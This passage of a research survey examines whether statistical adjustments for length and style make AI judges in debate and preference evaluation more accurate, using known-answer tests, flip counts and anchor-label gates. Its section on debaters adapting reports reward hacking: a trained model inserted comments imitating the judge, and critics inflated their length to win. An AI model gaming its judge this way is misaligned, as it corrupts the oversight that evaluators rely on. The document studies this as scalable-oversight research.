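If reversing the lengths reverses only the effect of length, the two win rates are $0.5+Q+L$ and $0.5+Q-L$, where $L$ is the part of the excellent document's advantage that goes with length and $Q$ is the rest. $L$ is then 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ is 7.0, with a 95% interval for $Q$ of 0.7 to 13.2. Yang and colleagues do not call $L$ bias. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting to a target length may have changed their quality in other ways.

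### Scoring arguments or scoring debaters

Debates can be scored in either way. If every argument has its own quality, the proof applies, and the problem is even worse than in Xu and colleagues' pools, because an argument in a debate is usually compared with only one other. A hundred debates then give 100 log-odds but leave 101 unknowns: a quality gap for each debate and one style coefficient. This is true for any measure of the difference in style.

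(Arena's ratio would matter if each argument met several opponents. For texts of 300, 200 and 100 words, the two neighbouring ratios are 0.20 and 0.33, which add up to 0.53, while the ratio between the longest and the shortest is 0.50. A fit could use that small mismatch to estimate $\gamma$, but the answer would depend on the ratio being exactly the right description of how length affects the judge.)

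If each debater has a single strength across many debates, the coefficient can be estimated, but it is confounded in the same way as a leaderboard's. When one model argues both sides, the strengths cancel and the coefficient measures only the association between length and winning. For example, a judge with no length bias might pick the right side in 80% of debates, whichever side is longer. If the right side is longer in 70% of debates because it has more evidence to present, the longer argument wins 62% of the time ($0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2$), and the fitted coefficient is 0.49 in favour of longer arguments. Subtracting it would push verdicts towards the shorter side, which is wrong in 70% of the debates.

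Using that coefficient to adjust individual verdicts carries the error into each of them. Fitting separate strengths for the right and wrong sides would remove the error in this example, since the judge is equally accurate whichever side is longer. But fitting them requires knowing which side is right.

### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues justify their adjustment in causal terms. They treat length as a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Changing the model changes the content of a response and also its length, and both can affect the judge. They want to keep the first effect and remove the second, so they draw on methods for estimating what statisticians call the controlled direct effect:

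$$\text{CDE}(\ell)=\mathbb{E}[Y(m,\ell)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(b,\ell)].$$

$Y(m,\ell)$ is the verdict model $m$ would receive if it wrote a response of length $\ell$, and $Y(b,\ell)$ is the same for the baseline. For the total effect, by contrast, each model writes as much as it normally does.

A regression can estimate the controlled direct effect only if nothing unmeasured influences both length and the verdict. In an argument, evidence influences both. A debater with three good pieces of evidence needs more words than a debater with one and will be more convincing to a competent judge.

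Even an experiment removes this difficulty only if it varies length itself. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, splits its effects on document quality scores into a direct part and a part that comes through word count. Word count accounted for about 33% of the effect in one task and 73% in another. Both figures assume that no unmeasured factor affects both word count and quality, which the paper calls a strong assumption that may not hold.

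A second scorer can sometimes help separate style from quality. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed internal patterns linked to empathy from the language model Gemma. A GPT-4o judge then rated the model's responses 0.40 points lower on one kind of empathy, but the drop shrank to 0.13 when length was held fixed. A separate classifier that does not favor longer responses also found a drop with length held fixed, so the judge's length bias did not fully explain the drop in its ratings. The paper notes that adjusting for length cannot rule out other changes caused by removing the patterns.

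The main objection to treating length as a nuisance is that an argument may need words to state its evidence. A debater might need 300 words for a three-step proof while the opponent asserts the wrong answer in 150. "Equal length" could then mean cutting the proof in half or adding 150 empty words to the assertion. These are very different contests, and nothing in the regression determines which one it estimates. One simplifying assumption that Dubois and colleagues list for their method is that we want to compare responses as if they were equally long.

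Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, support the objection with experiments on AlpacaEval. Pasting the same GPT-4 response three times lowered its win rate below the original's 50%. Asking for a detailed response raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly by adding information. Even so, their version of the benchmark selects a baseline response of similar length to the one being tested. This avoids having to predict what a shorter response would have been like, but it can't be done in a debate, where the opponent is already fixed.

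Some adjustment may still be justified despite this objection. A judge can give longer arguments more credit than their extra evidence deserves, and removing only that excess would help. But the size of the excess can't be determined from the verdicts alone.

### Information from outside the verdicts

Two kinds of outside information could help separate style from quality. The first is a set of questions with correct answers. If longer arguments win more often than they are right, judges are giving length too much credit, and comparing raw and adjusted verdicts with the answers shows whether the adjustment helps. The second is a set of trusted verdicts, known as anchor labels. Even a small set can guide the decision to apply the adjustment.

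The other is the same content in two styles. A long and a short version of one argument share a single quality, so in a comparison between them $\theta$ cancels:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma(x_{\text{long}}-x_{\text{short}}).$$

The verdict then depends only on $\gamma$, as long as the rewriting left the content unchanged and the judge reads the two versions in both orders.

*Judging the Judges* compares original responses with expanded ones, and complete responses with truncated ones. A judge that only counts words and a judge that assesses only quality will both prefer the complete response to the truncated one, so that comparison alone cannot distinguish them. The expanded responses can, because their extra text is mostly filler and only the word-counting judge will favour it. Claude leaned towards the shorter text in the expanded pairs but chose the complete response over the truncated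 one 96% of the time.

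## Accuracy on questions with known answers

The most direct check on a style adjustment is a known-answer test, which compares raw and adjusted verdicts with independently established answers. The test is easy to score, but the result can mislead if correct answers happen to be shorter than wrong ones, or if whoever supplied the labels shares the judge's preference for longer answers.

### Running the test

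For debates, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect debates about questions with an independent answer key, such as mathematics problems with checked solutions or the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used.
2. Divide the questions into two sets, keeping all debates about the same question together.
3. Have the judge assess each debate in both speaking orders, and average the log-odds.
4. Estimate the style coefficients on one set of questions and freeze them.
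5. Apply them to the other set, and count the verdicts that the adjustment corrects and the verdicts that it spoils.

Coefficients must be estimated and tested on separate sets of questions because they can fit chance patterns in the questions used to estimate them. When questions are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, which scores each question once, using coefficients estimated on other questions.

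Averaging results over both orders cancels any constant advantage of speaking first. Two standalone arguments can be swapped, but a debate with rebuttals has to be rerun with the other side opening, because later speeches respond to earlier ones.

A cruder way of using both orders is to declare a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* tried this on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response in every pair is correct, so a tie always counts as an error. The accuracy of all five AI judges fell, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

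### Counting good and bad flips

Only flipped verdicts can change accuracy. If an adjustment corrects $c$ verdicts and spoils $b$ verdicts in $n$ debates, accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$.

In a hypothetical set of 400 debates, the raw verdict is right 280 times, or 70%. The adjustment changes 30 verdicts, 20 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, so the adjusted verdict is right 290 times, or 72.5%.

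McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain the gain. If the adjustment were useless, each flip would be as likely to spoil a verdict as to correct one, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

(If the split is exactly even, $p$ is 1.) For 20 good flips and 10 bad ones, $p$ is about 0.10, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. Other outcomes of the same 400 debates would have been more or less convincing:

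| Flips | Corrected | Spoiled | Adjusted accuracy | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 72.5% | 0.10 |
| 30 | 22 | 8 | 73.5% | 0.016 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 75.0% | 0.013 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 70.0% | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the adjustment changes the winner of 15% of the debates, which could easily reorder a ranking of debaters, but accuracy does not change. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about its own correction and reports the number of reversed preferences separately from accuracy.

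The test has to use the verdicts that flipped, not just the two accuracies, because both accuracies come from the same 400 debates. The margin of error on the difference is therefore 2.7 points. It would be 6.3 points if the 70% and the 72.5% came from separate sets of 400 debates.

An adjustment raises accuracy only if the raw verdict was wrong in more than half of the debates it flips. In the example, the judge is right in 70% of all debates but in only 33% of the flipped ones. Adjustments mostly flip close verdicts, on which judges are less reliable than usual. But a judge that is merely unsure will still be right about half the time, so an adjustment helps only if style has pushed the judge's accuracy in the flipped debates below 50%.

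### When there are many tests

*Judging the Judges* reports these counts for several strategies for making AI judges more reliable. The strategies change the prompt or the number of judgments, so they are not style adjustments, but the counting is the same. The paper compared them on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preference labels, and allowed ties as verdicts. The "combined" strategy prompts the judge for a scored rubric and step-by-step reasoning, runs the prompt in both orders, and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree.

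| Judge and strategy | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in points | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 69 | 23 | +11.5 | <0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 47 | 17 | +7.5 | 0.0003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 62 | 33 | +7.3 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, combined | 45 | 27 | +4.5 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o, combined | 42 | 39 | +0.8 | 0.82 |

In GPT-4o's row, 81 verdicts switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of only three correct verdicts.

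The main comparison tested four strategies on each of five judges, for a total of 20 tests. If none of the strategies had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. *Judging the Judges* therefore applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Only the results in the top two rows remain significant after the correction. A regression on the same verdicts gave a p-value of 0.0009 for Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which also remains significant by that method. Llama's gain looks significant without the correction, but not with it under either method.

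Style adjustments create even more chances for a lucky result. Four style features give 15 possible combinations to adjust for, and choosing between ratios and differences or between judges adds more options. Anyone who tries them all and reports the best should select it using the first set of questions, so that the second set is used for a single test.

### Fifteen judges and a spurious feature

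Xu and colleagues also used overviews of the Moon to test whether style adjustment helps identify the best texts. Each pool contained 30 overviews, exactly five of which were entirely true. The researchers added the empty clauses to half the texts, chosen almost independently of quality. Fifteen AI judges compared pairs of texts in both orders, giving up to 870 verdicts per pool. The researchers then ranked the texts with and without an adjustment for the added clauses and measured recall, the share of the five best texts that ranked in the top five.

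| Judge | Pools | Raw recall | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

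The adjustment raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five cheap judges at the top of the table. The gains are statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, with p-values of 0.010 and 0.016 after correction for multiple tests. Gains of any size for the other three could not have been significant, because the test treats each pool as one observation. With $n$ pools, its p-value cannot fall below $2/2^n$, which is 0.06 for five pools and 0.25 for three. Treating the five judges as the observations instead gives an average gain of 0.24 with a p-value of 0.0005.

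Most of the stronger judges found all five best texts without the adjustment, so it had nothing to improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred the shorter texts, and the adjustment lowered its recall. Such losses are normal when the bias being estimated is small or absent. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, the adjustment lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

Length residualisation, a much simpler correction, raised recall as much as the full model did, from 0.61 to 0.85 averaged over the biased judges. It ranks the texts without any style term, fits a line that predicts their scores from length, and keeps the difference between each score and its prediction. Taking a majority vote over both orders left recall at 0.61, since swapping the order does not correct for length.

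These results are good evidence that an adjustment can recover quality when a feature is spurious. Llama's recall also rose from 0.46 to 0.72 in a second set of pools about Python and algorithms. But the researchers made the feature spurious on purpose, by rejecting any assignment of the added clauses whose correlation with quality reached 0.12. An adjustment without labels relies on the feature being unrelated to quality, which may not be true of real arguments. Recall also measures a ranking built from hundreds of verdicts, so a gain of 0.32 in recall does not mean that 32% more individual verdicts are right.

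### LLMBar and the choose-the-shorter control

LLMBar is closer to a debate, because the judge compares two texts, one of which is right. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) assembled its 419 pairs of responses in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other does not. The Natural set has 100 pairs from existing datasets, edited until one response was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the wrong response tends to look better.

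Zeng and colleagues built the largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, by giving an instruction to a weak model and a similar but different instruction to a stronger writer. The weak model's response is correct, while the other is more polished but answers the wrong request. They then ran ChatGPT-based judges on every pair and discarded pairs for which most verdicts were right. Judges' raw accuracy on the remaining pairs is therefore unusually low, so an adjustment has more errors to correct than in an ordinary sample.

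Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge all 419 pairs in both orders. They then trained a logistic model to predict the correct response from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting. Five-fold cross-validation kept the training pairs separate from the test pairs.

| Subset | Pairs | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Manual (written by hand) | 46 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
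| Natural | 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The most favorable result for style adjustment is on Neighbor, where it produced about 37 more correct verdicts out of 134, far too many for luck. But a preference for shorter responses could explain the gain, because the correct response was the longer one in only 13% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter response, without reading either, would score about 0.87, slightly above the adjusted judge.

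The logistic model learned from the correct labels, so it could learn that shorter responses are usually right and rely on that with little help from the judge's score. In that case, high accuracy would reflect how Zeng and colleagues built the pairs and need not mean that the adjustment uncovered the judge's real opinion. A fair test would also train the model on length and formatting alone. If accuracy stayed at 0.86, the judge's score would be adding nothing to the accuracy of the adjusted verdicts.

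The published rates also raise doubts about the diagnosis of length bias. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer response in 40% of Neighbor pairs, although the longer response is wrong in 87% of them. Xu and colleagues therefore call it biased. But it still chose the longer response less than half the time, so a length coefficient estimated from its verdicts without labels would be negative. Subtracting it would push verdicts towards the longer response, which is usually wrong. The supervised model moved verdicts the other way, so its success is no evidence for an adjustment fitted to verdicts alone. Xu and colleagues also note that the experiment validates correction with labels, not their method without them.

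If GPT-4o-mini was right in 58% of pairs and chose the longer response in 40%, and the longer response was correct in 13%, then it was right in about 60% of pairs when the shorter response was correct and about 42% when the longer one was. A judge that simply preferred longer responses would be more accurate when the longer response was correct. The 42% is based on only about 17 pairs, but it suggests that the judge's main difficulty was telling which response followed the instruction.

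If so, helping the judge read the responses should work better than correcting its verdicts, and other results support this. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy on Neighbor from 64.2% to 85.4% by changing the prompt. They gave the model general rules for judging, had it write criteria for a good response to each instruction, and had it draft its own response for comparison. The resulting accuracy is about the same as the logistic model's, though with a stronger judge. The prompt contains no labels from which GPT-4 could learn that shorter responses are right.

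Yin and colleagues found that prompts help newer judges too. Prompting Gemma 4 26B to criticise its first verdict for bias and then judge again raised its accuracy on a test of bias towards longer answers from 76.4% to 91.6%. A prompt that named the bias in advance raised its accuracy on a test of deference to authority from 51.0% to 74.8%. Tests of a style adjustment should compare it with these prompts as well as with the raw verdict.

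### The gains from reward calibration

The choose-the-shorter control is also relevant to an older and much larger test. Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models for response length. Reward models are AI models whose scores for responses are used to train other models. The response with the higher score counts as the model's choice. They subtracted from each response's score the average score of responses of similar length, estimated with a locally weighted regression, a curve fitted mainly to nearby points. The correction didn't use labels showing which response was correct, so accuracy was an independent check.

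The accuracy test used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses with one response in each pair marked as better. The score is the average accuracy on four groups of pairs: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The best version of the correction also subtracted a fixed penalty for length, and it raised the score by 3.11 points on average. Four models lost accuracy, none by more than about a point. Correcting for the number of lists and other formatting instead of length raised the score by 1.86 points.

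The 3.11-point gain is a real improvement in agreement with the labels, and nearly every model improved. But Huang and colleagues also report that always choosing the shorter response scores 60% on RewardBench, so pushing verdicts towards shorter responses would help somewhat even if the reward models had no bias. The best results came when the correction was 1.4 times the strength needed to remove the correlation between length and score. At that strength, shorter responses tend to get higher scores, so part of the gain comes from using length as evidence. Choosing shorter responses cannot explain everything, since the original models were often much more accurate than 60%, but it makes the 3.11-point gain an uncertain measure of how much bias the correction removed.

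The advantage of short responses also varies greatly within the benchmark. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) gives the share of RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is longer:

| Type of question | Correct response is longer | Accuracy of always choosing the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | about 21% |
| Difficult chat | 29.6% | about 70% |
| Safety | 41.9% | about 58% |
| Coding | 35.7% | about 64% |
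| Mathematics | 6.5% | about 94% |

Huang and colleagues report that choosing the shorter response is 90% accurate on difficult chat questions, which conflicts with the 70% implied here. Pairs of equal length could explain a small discrepancy but are unlikely to explain one of 20 points. At either figure, the rule is much more accurate than guessing on the questions that Huang and colleagues singled out to show that biased models gain most from correction.

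One remedy is to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the correct response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this for a reward model trained to be less sensitive to length. The model's accuracy fell on the 58% of test pairs where the better response was longer and rose on those where it was shorter. Any push towards brevity, justified or not, would be expected to have this effect. The overall change in accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions, while the separate figures show how much accuracy the adjustment loses on one kind of pair and gains on the other.

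### Labels that may reward length

Xu and colleagues also tried their adjustment on two datasets in which nobody had separated length from quality, and it lowered recall on both. Adjusting for word count lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 across 20 articles in SummEval, which contains machine-written summaries with human scores. Recall of the best two answers fell from 0.58 to 0.52 in Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4.

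Xu and colleagues conclude that length is a legitimate sign of quality in these datasets. For example, a longer summary can cover more of an article. But the same fall in recall would appear if the people and the model that supplied the labels simply liked longer texts. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 rewards detail in Nectar. If it rewards more detail than readers need, the adjustment may have improved the ranking while reducing its agreement with GPT-4.

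A few biased labels can reverse a result. Suppose all 30 flips in the example above go from the longer argument to the shorter one, and 20 of them are corrections. If the labels wrongly favour the longer argument in 6 of those 20 debates, the test counts 14 corrected and 16 spoiled, so a real gain of 2.5 points appears as a loss of half a point. Random label errors are less dangerous. If each label is wrong with probability $e$, the expected gain is multiplied by $1-2e$, which keeps its sign as long as the labels are right more often than not.

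Preference labels are especially prone to this problem. Zeng and colleagues point out that annotators agreed with one another on only 66% of pairs in one widely used dataset and 63% in MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. They show a pair with no discernible difference in quality, whose label may only reflect an annotator's preference for longer responses. On LLMBar, where labels depend on whether a response follows the instruction, experts agreed on 94% of pairs.

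In *Judging the Judges*, the combined strategy raised Llama 3.3-70B's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 65.0% to 69.5% but lowered its accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Ties explain part of the difference. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs ties, and the combined strategy raised Llama's number of ties from 14 to 80. LLMBar has no ties, so every tie Llama declared there was an error. The strategy made Llama better at predicting people's judgments but worse at picking the correct response, which is what a debate judge needs to do well.

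Even sensible labels can correlate with length. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long texts, the rejected responses are more often short. The paper cautions that this may not be a bias towards verbosity, because many of the preferred responses come from more capable models. If adjusting for length lowers accuracy on this benchmark, the cause could be that those models write better long texts, that the labels favour length, or both.

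Pairs of similar length help to show whether an adjustment improves accuracy generally or just favours one length. *RewardBench* (2024) has a subset in which the better responses come from a model averaging 1,790 characters and the worse ones from a model averaging 1,774. The two responses in a pair can still differ in length, so matching each pair individually would be stricter. An adjustment for length should change few verdicts between texts of equal length. If accuracy on those texts changes much, something other than length bias is responsible.

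Using questions with an objective answer key, such as mathematics problems or detective stories, avoids biased labels. Correctness can still correlate with length, for instance if the side defending the wrong answer needs more words to hide a mistake. The adjusted judge must therefore also be more accurate than a rule based on length alone.

### Errors that do not come from style

A style adjustment can only correct errors that style caused, and in some tasks those may be a small share. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges grade 224 real exam solutions by high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same score as the human expert on 37.7% of them and was off by at least two points on 28.7%. A second human grader marked 50 of the solutions, gave the same score as the expert on 82% of those, and never differed by two points or more.

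Students' work is often untidy, so Mao and colleagues tested whether poor presentation caused the judge's grading errors. They took 72 solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points, rewrote them in a standard style while trying to preserve the reasoning, and had them graded again. The new scores were still off by at least two points for 64 solutions (88.9%) and exactly right for only two.

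This suggests that untidy presentation caused few of the large errors. Rewriting may have helped even less than it appears, because some grades would have improved by chance if the judge had marked the original solutions again. The test also can't show whether rewriting would raise overall accuracy, because Mao and colleagues rewrote only misjudged solutions and so couldn't count the accurate grades that rewriting would have made worse.

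Their study of 64 badly misjudged solutions points to other causes. In 26 cases, the judge mainly misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving credit where the marking scheme allowed none. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps, which are partly matters of presentation.

Grading one solution differs from choosing between two arguments, and so does rewriting a text before judgment from applying a statistical correction afterwards. But if a judge picks the wrong side because it can't follow the proof, subtracting a term for length will correct the verdict only by luck.

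### Deciding with a few trusted labels

An adjustment helps in some settings and harms in others, so Xu and colleagues suggest using anchor labels to decide case by case. Their rule, which they call a gate, applies the adjustment only if the adjusted model agrees with the anchor labels at least as well as the unadjusted model does. They tested the gate on pools in which length was a spurious sign of quality and pools in which it was a legitimate one, drawing the anchor labels at random 100 times for each pool.

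| Anchor labels | Adjustment on when length is spurious | Adjustment left off when length is spurious | Wrongly switched on, out of 6,000 decisions | Recall with the gate when length is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 78% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 34% | 66% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 51% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | 41% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 51% | 49% | 0 | 0.74 |

The gate almost never switched on a harmful adjustment. However, the 6,000 decisions came from only 60 pools, and repeated draws from one pool are not independent. Even with no failures in 60 pools, the true share of pools with a failure could be as high as 6%. With five anchor labels, the upper limit is 11.5%.

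Because the gate is cautious, it misses many useful corrections. Even at its best, with 40 anchor labels, it left the adjustment off in 41% of the cases where length was spurious. Recall was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the raw ranking and 0.85 when the adjustment was always on, so the gate achieved a little over 60% of the gain from always adjusting. With five labels, it achieved about a quarter.

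Two wrong decisions in 6,000 are far fewer than the rule as written should produce. The rule accepts equal agreement, so it should switch the adjustment on whenever the raw and adjusted models tie. With five labels, they should tie often, even when length is legitimate. The experiment probably used a stricter rule than the one described, and anyone who copies the written rule will likely accept harmful adjustments more often.

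Forty random labels would be less informative for individual debate verdicts than they were for ranking a pool. In the example with 400 debates and 30 flips, a random sample of 40 debates contains about three flips. A typical result would be two verdicts corrected and one spoiled, which would prove very little. It's more efficient to apply the adjustment first and label only the debates it flips. Those 30 labels determine the change in accuracy exactly, because the other 370 verdicts stay the same.

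Anchor labels can also determine how large a correction should be, not just whether to apply one. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) uses pairs of raw and trusted scores to learn how to convert an AI judge's score into an estimate of the human rating. A linear correction is intended for small sets of labels. With 1,500 labels, a neural network did better on every measure because it could also correct nonlinear distortions. Both methods aim to reproduce human ratings, so they would preserve any preference the raters have for length.

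The same caution applies to cheap anchor labels. Xu and colleagues estimate that 40 labels from a strong AI judge cost about \$0.14, ten times as much as having a cheap judge evaluate a pool. They propose reusing one decision for many pools of the same kind, which reduces the overhead to about 10% after 100 pools. The saving depends on the assumptions that the strong judge doesn't share the cheap one's bias and that length relates to quality in the later pools as it did in the first.

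## Whether gains carry over to questions without known answers

A style adjustment can pass a known-answer test and still make judges less accurate on the questions that debate is meant for. The objection has three premises:

1. Developers want debate for questions whose answers nobody can check.
2. A known-answer test can only use questions whose answers somebody has checked.
3. Whether an adjustment helps depends on how style relates to truth, which may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions.

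Even if all three hold, a gain on questions with known answers supports using the adjustment on questions without them only if style relates to truth in the same way for both.

Few dispute that debate is needed for questions without known answers, since, as Kenton and colleagues point out, developers who had the correct answers would train on them directly instead of relying on an AI judge. Questions with known answers are by definition checkable, though not necessarily by the judge. The dispute is over whether style relates to truth in the same way on both kinds of question, and that relation already varies a lot among checkable ones. The correct response is the longer one in 79% of RewardBench's chat pairs but only 6.5% of its mathematics pairs. There is no obvious reason to expect debates about a research plan to resemble either.

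### How a gain can turn into a loss

Here is an invented example, in which the "better-styled" side is the one whose presentation the judge prefers:

| Better-styled side | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Share of test debates | Share of later debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right side | 90% | 80% | 1/3 | 60% |
| Neither | 75% | 75% | 1/3 | 30% |
| The wrong side | 55% | 70% | 1/3 | 10% |

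In the test, the adjustment raises average accuracy from 73.3% to 75%. In the later debates it lowers accuracy from 82% to 77.5%, even though the accuracy figures in each row are the same as in the test. If $a$ is the share of debates in which the right side has the better style and $c$ the share in which the wrong side does, the adjustment changes accuracy by $15c-10a$ percentage points, so it helps only if $c$ is more than two-thirds of $a$.

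Bayes' rule shows why no fixed correction works for every mix. When the judge picks the better-styled side, the odds that this side is right are

$$\frac{0.90}{0.45}\times\frac{a}{c}.$$

The judge picks the better-styled side 90% of the time when that side is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. These rates describe the judge, but the odds that such a pick is correct also depend on how often the better-styled side is right in the questions being judged. If it is right as often as it is wrong, the odds are 2 to 1. In the later debates, where it is right 60% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, the odds are 12 to 1. If those two percentages were swapped, the odds would be 1 to 3.

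A similar reversal is possible with real judges. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied AI judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. The judges favoured answers with more explanation and detail, even when the image contradicted them. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 85.3% of pairs where the annotators preferred the more informative answer, and on 26.3% where they preferred the other. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer as a reference, these figures changed to 80.7% and 31.8%. Overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%, because the more informative answer was the wrong choice in only 32% of pairs. If it had been wrong in 50% of pairs, the same two changes would have raised accuracy by about half a point. They would cancel out at about 46%.

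Zou and colleagues' own method avoids this problem. The judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into one reference and compares the originals with it. Accuracy rose to 90.1% and 45.3%, so the method would help whatever the mix. It changes how the judge works. A style adjustment that only moves verdicts away from the better-styled side can't help with every mix, because when that side is right, every verdict the adjustment changes becomes wrong.

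The judge's reaction to style can also vary with the subject. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measured how presentation cues changed the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave on nine benchmarks. A cue that appealed to consensus lowered scores by about 2 points on two reasoning benchmarks and by about 1.2 on benchmarks that depend more on knowledge. A correction estimated on the knowledge questions would therefore be about 40% too small for the reasoning questions. Other cues had more consistent effects. For example, one about a source's prestige lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points on all nine benchmarks.

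### When debaters adapt

Even on the same questions, a style can come to indicate something different once debaters learn what wins. Google DeepMind's debate training, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, gives the clearest view of this because it used mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the single-player baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who attacked the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic received the rest. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers, so the researchers could use those answers to measure the judge's accuracy.

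Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $t$ be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If a share $s$ of all solutions is correct and the judge accepts a share $m$ of them all, then

$$\text{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m(1-m)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81% and its MCC is 0.53. If the solver then learns to be more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 72% but the MCC drops to 0.20. Accuracy understates the damage because a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time.

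In the single-player baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the model's reward rose. The model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. In the debate version, the MCC held steady for much longer. The share of problems the solver got right peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and stayed near its peak while the baseline's declined.

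That stability depended on the word limit for critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit, where critiques grew longer and longer and won almost every time. A long critique is poor evidence of a mistake if the critic writes one whether or not the solution is correct. Confident wording probably became less informative too, even with the limit. Early in training, the critic often conceded, as its prompt told it to do when a solution was correct, but later it rarely did.

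A style coefficient estimated before training may therefore be wrong afterwards. A correction for length and headings also has no term for imitating the judge, which may be the feature that matters most by then. Kenton and colleagues didn't estimate style coefficients, so the size of the change is unknown. Training doesn't always make judges less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that it made them more accurate. If arguments become more informative with practice, an old correction could be too strong.

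### How far better test questions can go

One reply to the objection is to choose questions that are hard for the judge but whose answers someone else knows. Elasky and colleagues did this with coding problems and logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself, judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 points. This score gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers.

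Results from such stand-ins vary even when the questions stay the same. On the coding problems, a critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for one pairing of debater and judge, but the changes for two other pairings, 1.4 and −0.2 points, could be chance. Rewording the judge's prompt cut the 14.0-point gain to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that the benefit extends to tasks without automatic checks, and they advise developers to compare critic and judge on the kind of task the developers care about. Style adjustments need at least as much caution. They also need a new test for each judge, since the debates that helped human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues made little difference to most AI judges.

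Another reply is to imitate a gap in expertise by withholding from the judge something the debaters know. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debates about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read. The debaters can support their claims with verified quotations. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used a related design in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, giving AI debaters reference sources on COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after.

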